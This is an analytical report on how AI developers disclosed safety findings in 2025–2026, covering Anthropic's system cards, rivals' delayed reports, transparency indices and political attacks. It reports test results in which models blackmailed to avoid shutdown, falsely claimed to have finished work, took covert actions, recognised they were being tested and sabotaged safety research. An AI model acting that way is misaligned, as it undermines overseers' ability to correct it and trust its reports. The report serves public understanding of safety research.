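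Anthropic kept publishing safety findings. When it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, it reported the results of some automated tests for dangerous capabilities, although its policy did not require new ones because the model was not notably more capable than Opus 4. In September, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported much better behaviour in alignment tests but acknowledged that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which made the improvement harder to trust. In October the company published a separate report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.

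### What rivals published in the rest of 2025

OpenAI also continued to disclose risks. In August 2025, it and Anthropic released the results of alignment tests each had run on the other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Models from both companies at least sometimes attempted blackmail when they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy rather than risk a wrong answer.

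The GPT-5 system card, published the same month, included a section on deception in ordinary use. OpenAI checked the models' reasoning in conversations resembling real ones and found signs of deception in 4.8% of o3's responses, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. These were mostly mundane failures, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

In September OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of scheming. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found some in models from several developers, including OpenAI. They then trained two OpenAI models to read a set of principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. In o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. The researchers warned that the training had also made the models more aware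 of being tested, and that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

Other developers disclosed less. Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in September to cover models that might resist correction or shutdown, and in November it reported tests of Gemini 3 Pro's ability to act stealthily and to understand its own situation. Those tests measure whether a model could undermine its overseers, not whether it would. xAI reported in its model card for Grok 4 that the model lied in 43% of cases on a standard test of honesty under pressure, but said little about the result. Meta released no new flagship model in those months and appears to have published nothing comparable.

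Goldman's fear did not come true at OpenAI, and there is no clear sign that it did at Google or xAI, which had not been publishing vivid misalignment findings beforehand. The differences between the companies could still reflect a chilling effect. The most alarming statements about OpenAI's and Google's models came from Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's frankest study came with a partial remedy. A developer worried about headlines might well wait to publish a problem until it could also announce progress on it.

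OpenAI also had its own reasons to continue. It had already included Apollo's deception tests in its system card for o3 in April, before the uproar over Opus 4. Businesses don't want an AI agent that lies about finishing a job, so research on deception improves the product. In July the European Union completed a code of practice under which developers assess the risk of losing control of their models, and OpenAI signed it. And once Anthropic began testing its competitors' models, a company could no longer keep such behaviour out of the news by not testing for it.

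For these reasons, it's hard to isolate the effect of the backlash. The backlash evidently didn't stop two of the leading developers from publishing. But no government had yet attacked either of them over such a finding, so their conduct in 2025 is weak evidence of how companies respond to such an attack.

### A second wave of alarm

The blackmail finding returned to the news in February 2026. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, shared a short clip from The Sydney Dialogue, a conference on security and technology. In it, Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, described how a model reacted when testers told it they would shut it down. According to Green, she spoke of "extreme reactions", including blackmail. The host asked whether the model had also been ready to kill someone. McGregor said yes and called it "a massive concern". The clip drew 3.7 million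 views on X.

Nothing she said was new. Anthropic had reported the blackmail nine months earlier, and the killing came from the emergency-alert scenario in its June study. Green wrongly traces the killing to the system card. The clip spread around the time Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma did not accuse the company of any specific wrongdoing, but many people took the two events together as a sign that the company was in trouble.

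Green argued that Anthropic had brought this on itself by publishing the finding in a technical document that few of its users would read. He compared the system card to a car's specifications manual, and said a manufacturer would never hide a warning about a dangerous airbag there when it could send every owner a plain-language recall notice. But the clip was in plain language, and it gave viewers a worse understanding of the tests than the card did, because McGregor's short answer left out that the scenarios were fictional and that the testers had removed the harmless options.

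The episode could discourage developers from publishing in a way that the first week's headlines did not, because a disclosed finding can still hurt the company after news coverage fades. Anyone can bring it up again when it suits them, in a form the company can't control, and staff who discuss it in public add to the risk. Anthropic nonetheless continued to report embarrassing findings through 2026.

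### Did the contrived scenario invite the misreading?

Summerfield and his co-authors would put much of the blame on the research itself. They compared work on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed his recordings and found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

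Summerfield and colleagues argued that the blackmail study had a similar flaw. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result shows that a model is capable of blackmail, but reveals little about how readily it would do the same in a less artificial situation. They suspected that other shutdown tests also seemed alarming largely because of the story. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if a model wavered between two desserts after researchers told it to recommend one and then told it that the other was better.

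They also objected to describing models as "willing" to do harm. A model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without revealing anything about how he behaves at home. Such loose language spread well beyond the tabloids. In the legal publication Lawfare, Salib summarised the June study as showing that nearly every model tested was "willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage, and even murder".

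Part of this criticism is hard to answer. The 84% figure looks like an estimate of how often blackmail happens, but it measures how often a model chose blackmail when the only alternative was being replaced. The system card said so, but readers had to reach the third paragraph to find out, and a percentage fits into a headline more easily than an experimental design. A harmless comparison scenario, with the same structure but no affair and no shutdown, would have made the result more informative and probably less alarming.

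The objection goes too far if it implies that developers shouldn't build extreme scenarios. Testers create unusual conditions to find failures before customers do, just as engineers crash cars on purpose. In the week of the launch, Fortune (2025) sensibly concluded that the test, however contrived, showed that a model without ethical options could reason its way to an unethical one. A less extreme scenario also wouldn't have prevented the anger about the model reporting users, which began with a researcher's post.

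If careless presentation caused much of the backlash, other developers could avoid a similar reaction without publishing less. OpenAI and Apollo's September study measured rates across many scenarios and compared them before and after training, which was close to what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Such work takes longer and costs more than describing a single startling test. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that insisting on every possible control could delay a study until it lost much of its value, and that early release is sometimes justified. A higher standard of proof also gives developers a respectable reason to delay reporting bad news about their own models.

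## Late, thin and missing safety reports in 2025

In spring and summer 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model with a late, thin or missing safety report. Unlike Anthropic, which had been ridiculed for disclosing too vividly, these companies disclosed too little. No US official appears to have publicly asked any of them to disclose more. If companies benefit from silence when nobody important draws conclusions from it, these four should have benefited.

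| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | Short card on April 16, test results on April 28, full report on June 27 | The release was "experimental" |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 5 | Brief card, no technical report | No known explanation |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | No system card | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | Card dated August 20 | No known explanation |

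### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about the model's safety tests. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the report and had not answered when asked whether British or American government testers had seen the model, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

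On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had not yet published a model card because the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback from a limited group. She said a card would follow at the proper launch. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted the model in more hands "asap", according to TIME.

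Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight, and only a brief section of the card covered safety. In Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its tests, but said it might instead have finished them and now be holding back results until a model reached all users. Google denied breaking any promise and said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

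On April 28 Google issued a 17-page update with specific results. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

### Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and Meta never published a technical report to follow it. Outsiders were still compiling the public details in January 2026, when *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) appeared with a notice that it was not an official Meta publication. Because anyone can download and modify Llama 4, and Meta cannot recall the copies, outsiders had more reason than usual to want its test results before release.

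Unlike Meta, OpenAI explained why it had not published a safety report. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. When CyberScoop asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 post that, like its White House promise, covered only frontier models.

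This was a fair interpretation of the promise, but it was a poor way to judge the model's risk. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it. As Kahn and Nolan observed, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users. That summer Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 was relatively willing to help with misuse, which is the kind of result a system card would normally contain.

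OpenAI still published system cards for some models, though. It released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1, and published a card for them the same day.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 the day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company did not respond when Fortune asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

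Some of the sharpest complaints came from competitors. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Futurism reported a similar complaint from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, six weeks after the release. TIME still wrote on August 29 that xAI had published no safety report for the model. The card contained news that people might have wanted in July. With its safeguards off, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where human experts score 22%. xAI responded with narrow filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. But it gave no date for the filters, so a reader can't tell whether the public had used the model without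 them for six weeks.

After that, xAI published model cards more regularly. It issued one for Grok 4 Fast in September (xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025) and another for Grok 4.1 in November (xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, 2025).

### The British lawmakers' letter

Britain was the exception to the official quiet. On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories included a former defence secretary, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter called the Gemini release a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

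PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the company gives it. It also demanded that Google set a timetable for future safety reports and state which government agencies and outside groups had tested each model, and when.

PauseAI's background paper *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes two separate complaints. The first is that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because it published its first report weeks late and left out external tests. The second is that Google plainly broke its promise to explain how governments were involved, because reporters asked and it would not answer. The second complaint is stronger, since the Seoul text set no deadline for reports.

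Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). It also told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had not told Fortune in April. The institute had received the model only after its public release.

Google does not appear to have accepted the demands for a timetable and a definition of deployment. But it released Gemini 3 Pro in November and reported safety tests of the model the same month. By then it had signed the European Union's code of practice, so the letter may have had little to do with the prompt reporting.

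The signatories spoke for themselves, not for the British government, which stayed out of the matter. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME noted that by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its AI legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. PauseAI UK had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London, not because Google was the worst offender.

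Even so, a letter from people with no power over Google coincided with an answer that reporters had failed to get for nearly five months. No government department asked Google a public question. This case suggests that one might have had some effect, although it is only a single case and Google gave up little by answering.

### How far did transparency fall?

The best-known measure of the decline is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check how many of 100 items each company discloses about its flagship model and its practices. Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14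 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

These figures overstate the change. The researchers rewrote the 100 criteria for the first time and made several stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. They also added four companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives their scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without these companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

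Much of the previous rise, from 37 in 2023, came from companies revealing new facts in reports they wrote for the index. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write one, but in 2025 only 30% did. Mistral and Anthropic stopped writing them, so the researchers had to collect the information on both companies themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Refusing to cooperate reduces voluntary disclosure, but it is different from hiding a dangerous test result.

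The index also covers little about danger. Only five of its 100 items concern risks and another five concern safeguards built into the model, while 20 concern training data and nine concern computing power, including the energy and water used. A developer could publish excellent tests for biological weapons and still score badly because it would not discuss its data. Anthropic publishes long system cards but was in a middle group that averaged 36.

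One of the five risk items fits the cases of 2025. It requires a company to disclose its risk evaluations at the time of release, so a late report earns no point. But Wan and colleagues found that companies generally do publish risk evaluations. The weaknesses were in the methods, the role of outside testers and the detail needed to repeat a test.

### What the better reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked more closely at those methods in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They examined three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of what an outsider needs to know to judge a test of chemical or biological capabilities. This includes how many questions the test had, how the developer prompted the model and how well human experts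 did.

For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google five of 19. Google published its full report on June 27, two months after OpenAI and a month after Anthropic, but it didn't give more detail on these tests.

All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave a sample test question, for instance, or fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities. None stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

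Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI used an easier, multiple-choice version of the virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's designers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that did not appear on the easier version.

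This comparison cannot show whether reporting declined, because Reed and colleagues examined no earlier reports. The companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, which left out the companies that had published almost nothing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies about twice a year. The table shows the panel's grades for sharing information, from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) and summer *AI Safety Index* (2026).

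| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | B | C | B− |
| xAI | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | C− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D+ | D |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had lower grades in July 2026 than a year earlier, but only xAI dropped a full grade. Besides safety reports, the panel grades companies on whether they publish their system prompts, sign voluntary codes, support safety legislation and answer the institute's own survey. xAI's grade fell after it answered the survey for the December edition but not the next one, while Meta did the reverse and its grade rose.

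A separate grade for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks on them, followed a different course. Between July and December 2025 it rose from C+ to B for Anthropic, from C to B for OpenAI, from C− to C+ for Google DeepMind and from F to D for xAI. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had slipped to C+ and xAI to D−. The grades therefore don't show a steady retreat in the area most relevant here, and they more clearly show a gap between the leading three companies and the rest.

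### Did officials cause it?

Companies were already publishing safety reports late before the Trump administration took office. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after releasing the model, under a president who had asked for such reports. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash that December, and the model still had no card in April 2025, according to Techsoma. Companies might have relaxed once they knew the election result, but that can't explain the GPT-4o delay, which came before the election.

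Gaps in safety reporting became more frequent after the inauguration. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a system card for its Deep Research tool in February, and the Gemini, Llama and GPT-4.1 releases, which also had gaps, followed within three weeks of each other. This pattern is consistent with the view that official indifference made matters worse, but also with the simpler explanation that companies were releasing models faster.

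Competition is the best-supported cause of the delays. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three months after Gemini 2.0 Flash and wanted it in users' hands as soon as possible. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. In the week it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

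It is harder to show that companies **shortened their testing**. Google said it had finished its internal tests before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, it withheld results it already had. But the UK's AI Security Institute got the model only after the public did, so at least some of the outside testing came late. The only public evidence that xAI had run any tests on Grok 4 by July is Hendrycks's statement that it had.

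**Commercial secrecy** is a good explanation for the index's low scores on data and computing power, where details could help a rival or a copyright plaintiff, but a poor one for thin safety reports. The human scores that Google left out of its Gemini report were already public, so omitting them protected no secret. Secrecy doesn't explain late reporting either, since Google published many of the withheld results a month later.

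Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide pressures. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14 under the same American officials, which is good evidence that officials' attitudes don't determine disclosure on their own. The gap is weaker evidence against the idea that official indifference lowers disclosure at most companies, because a comparison between companies doesn't show the effect of a cause they all share. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so were much more open than the rest, perhaps because their customers ask for information that officials don't.

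Haste seems to have caused the gaps in reporting, and official indifference probably mattered most in letting the companies' excuses stand. Google called a model "experimental" when anyone could use it, and OpenAI decided for itself which of its models were at the frontier. The White House had collected the companies' promises in 2023 and could have rejected either interpretation in a letter, but under a new president it did not want to, so the companies faced little penalty for the gaps.

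The two causes can also work together. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had allowed competition to override safety precautions. A company that spends an extra month on its safety report falls a month behind its rivals unless they have to do the same.

### Should critics go easier on a poor report?

xAI received little credit when it finally published a card and a safety framework in August 2025. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* attacked xAI's main safeguard against misalignment, a promise to keep the model's rate of lying below 50% on a standard test, objecting that the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The following week xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported in its card that the model had lied 71.9% of the time. An addition to the post pointed out that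 this broke xAI's own limit. It dismissed xAI's explanations, that the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, as excuses.

The criticism was fair, but it relied entirely on material that xAI had published. In July, when there was no card, critics could only point out that it was missing. Some people who study AI safety therefore argue that a company should never face more hostility for a shoddy report than for none. Otherwise the more open companies draw the hostility, and the others learn to publish nothing. They suggest that anyone who attacks an admission, however harshly, should also name the rivals that have not said whether they did the same thing, and call on them to answer. For example, after Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training, a critic could have asked OpenAI and Google whether they had ever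 made a similar mistake.

The argument against leniency is that it leads to poor reports. If any document with the right title earns credit, a company has reason to put as little work into it as possible. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do. Nearly ten pages of scores for coding, office work, research and search come before the first section on hacking, and several safety topics get a few lines each. Leniency can also mislead readers. Someone who trusted OpenAI's virology results would have believed that o3 was no better than o1.

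Criticism may even have helped push Google to disclose more. Bankston called the Gemini card meagre on April 17, and Google published a much longer version 11 days later. Google had already promised more detail, but only for the final release.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a company cares how its treatment compares with that of a rival that publishes nothing. Harsh criticism of a bad report need not discourage disclosure if critics are harsher about a missing one. The Future of Life Institute's panel more or less achieved this when it raised xAI's risk assessment grade from F to D after the August card. Journalists find it harder, because a published figure such as 71.9% can produce several stories and a missing report only one.

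The way critics respond to safety reports also matters. Transformer described an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its biological tests of o1-preview at all, but complained that the results didn't show whether the model was high-risk and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams before publishing them, and identified the best existing practice for each item on their checklist. A developer can answer this kind of criticism by adding the missing number to its next report, but it may decide that another report isn't worth writing if critics call the whole of the last one dreadful.

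## The White House charge of fear-mongering, October 2025 to spring 2026

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The administration had said nothing in public about missing safety reports, but it was now attacking a developer that published some of the longest ones.

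### The exchange

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had just published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". Most of the essay was personal, but one passage drew on the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before. Clark pointed out that the model showed far more signs of situational awareness than earlier models, meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. He ended by asking the public to demand more disclosure, and told people worried about misaligned AI, "Force us to publish details on this."

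Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). California's governor had signed SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, about two weeks earlier. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly, and that OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He compared the disclosure he wanted to the labels on food and medicine.

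Sacks attacked an essay and a lobbying position. In his post, he didn't dispute any test result or ask Anthropic to publish less about its models. Another developer could have concluded that it was safe to publish system cards as long as nobody at the company wrote essays about them or supported bills. But Clark had taken some of his most vivid evidence from a system card, so the essays and the cards are hard to separate.

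Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, soon joined in, complaining of an "AI safety industrial complex" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" and also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was not among those Hoffman praised, endorsed Sacks in one word.

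Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He noted that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". The administration did have other reasons to be hostile. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and criticised the administration's policy on chip exports, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". This makes it hard to say how much of the hostility was about the warnings.

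Amodei (2025) replied to Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed Anthropic's government work, including a $200 million defence agreement, and said he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance's recent comments on AI. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He promised to "keep being honest and straightforward".

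Amodei did not mention Clark's essay or any finding about deception or weapons. He cited system cards only to show that Anthropic's models were becoming more politically neutral, which explains 404 Media's headline, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. If official hostility softened anything at Anthropic that autumn, it softened statements like this one. The softer tone had ended by January 2026, when Amodei wrote in a long essay of warning that "humanity needs to wake up".

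### What Sacks said about the findings

In spring 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, criticised Anthropic's blackmail study on television. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the result they wanted. He argued that they had made blackmail the only logical choice, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour outside a test.

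Much of this criticism resembled that of researchers at the British AI Security Institute, who had also objected that the scenario left the model few alternatives. Anthropic had said the same in the original card. But the British researchers wanted better evidence, while Sacks called the study "irresponsible" and said it was designed to produce a headline. A developer can satisfy critics who want better evidence by adding a comparison scenario, but it's hard to see what would satisfy a critic like Sacks, short of not running the study.

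Sacks was milder about Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access in April 2026. On the *All-In* podcast, he said Anthropic had a pattern of using fear to market new products, and gave the blackmail study and the 2019 launch of GPT-2 as examples. OpenAI made GPT-2, though Amodei and Clark both worked there at the time. Sacks conceded that the concern about Mythos was more legitimate, because a model that is better at writing code will also find more bugs. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya thought it was mostly theatre, but agreed that people had to take it seriously.

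Other officials treated the Mythos finding as real. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* relays reports that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned technology executives about the security of their models before Anthropic announced Mythos, and that Trump officials urged Wall Street banks to test it. A hacking result that defenders could act on immediately thus got some serious official attention, while a misalignment result from a staged scenario got scorn. A developer that adapted to this treatment would keep reporting its models' capabilities but say less about their misbehavior.

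### The case that alarm is marketing

Sacks's charge could hold even if the risks are real and Anthropic's results are genuine. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a critical review of an *All-In* episode, credits the hosts with repeatedly agreeing that the existential risk from AI is real. When a developer publishes alarming findings along with a new model, customers learn from the news coverage that the model is powerful. The same findings give legislators a reason to pass rules, which cost a large company relatively little to follow.

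Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from Anthropic's own staff. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers a concrete example, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (reposted in Willison, 2026). Clark had written in his essay that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Both were plainly thinking about the political effect of what they published, though neither was confessing to dishonesty.

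Critics outside government raised similar doubts about Anthropic's report of November 13, 2025. The company said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun had a stake in the debate because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released its Llama models for anyone to download.

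Security researchers complained more specifically that Anthropic had left out the indicators of compromise, traces such as domain names and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. The security firm Volexity had included such indicators a month earlier in its report on hackers who appeared to be using AI. The researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had said a Claude model could find complex software flaws. On closer inspection, the model seemed to have made up both a flaw and its repair.

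Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were less dismissive. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and thought humans had directed more of the operation than Anthropic implied. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected exaggeration, but found some details convincing, including Anthropic's admission that Claude had produced false findings that the attackers had to correct. Both thought even partial automation would make such attacks easier.

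The security researchers wanted Anthropic to disclose more. Anthropic could have answered them by publishing the missing traces or explaining how it arrived at 80% to 90%. A developer that treats their criticism the same as Sacks's and decides to say less has misunderstood it.

### How well the replies hold up

The complaint about timing is weak. Developers publish system cards at launch because that is when people start using the model, and for much of 2025 critics faulted Google and xAI for publishing their reports after launch. Anthropic published its study of blackmail by 16 models a month after launching Claude Opus 4, and its own model's results were among the worst.

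Anthropic also doesn't rely on fear in its most obvious sales material. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, black-hole physics, faster output and a lower price. Safety and alignment are the fourth of five sections. But the page also tells organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that they can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, so the danger that justifies restricting a model can still help advertise it.

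The Mythos warning has held up better than the sceptics expected. Techdirt describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May 2026, while the company raced to fix weaknesses that the model was finding at an unprecedented rate. One engineer still asked whether Mythos had lived up to the hype, but Microsoft would not have assigned so many people to the problem if the threat were only publicity.

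The argument about smaller rivals continued into the summer. In August 2026 Sacks, who had by then left his AI post, repeated the capture charge and warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He acknowledged that big restaurant chains probably comply with food regulations more easily than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

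The $500 million exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 crushes startups, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that the law favors Anthropic over its large competitors. A law that requires publication adds little work for a company that already publishes long safety reports and more for one that publishes thin ones, so Anthropic probably does gain something relative to xAI or Meta. Any transparency law would have this effect, though, since its purpose is to make less open companies disclose more.

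LeCun's later conduct also shows that someone can doubt the warnings without supporting official action against Anthropic. When the US government cut off foreign access to the company's newest models in June 2026, he compared the move to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

### Anthropic's system cards before and after

If the attacks had discouraged Anthropic, its later system cards should contain fewer or vaguer admissions. The cards at first grew longer, from about 120 pages for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 232 for Claude Opus 4.7 the following year. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached 319 pages in June 2026, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The September card for their successors fell to somewhat over 200. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic was by then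 also publishing frequent, separate risk reports, so the shorter card may not mean that it disclosed less.

Page counts say little about candour in any case. The table compares some of the least flattering or most worrying results.

| System card | Dangerous capabilities | Misalignment and weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Blackmail in a test; early versions obeyed harmful instructions |
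| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Biological risks required expanded safeguards | Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research in a test |
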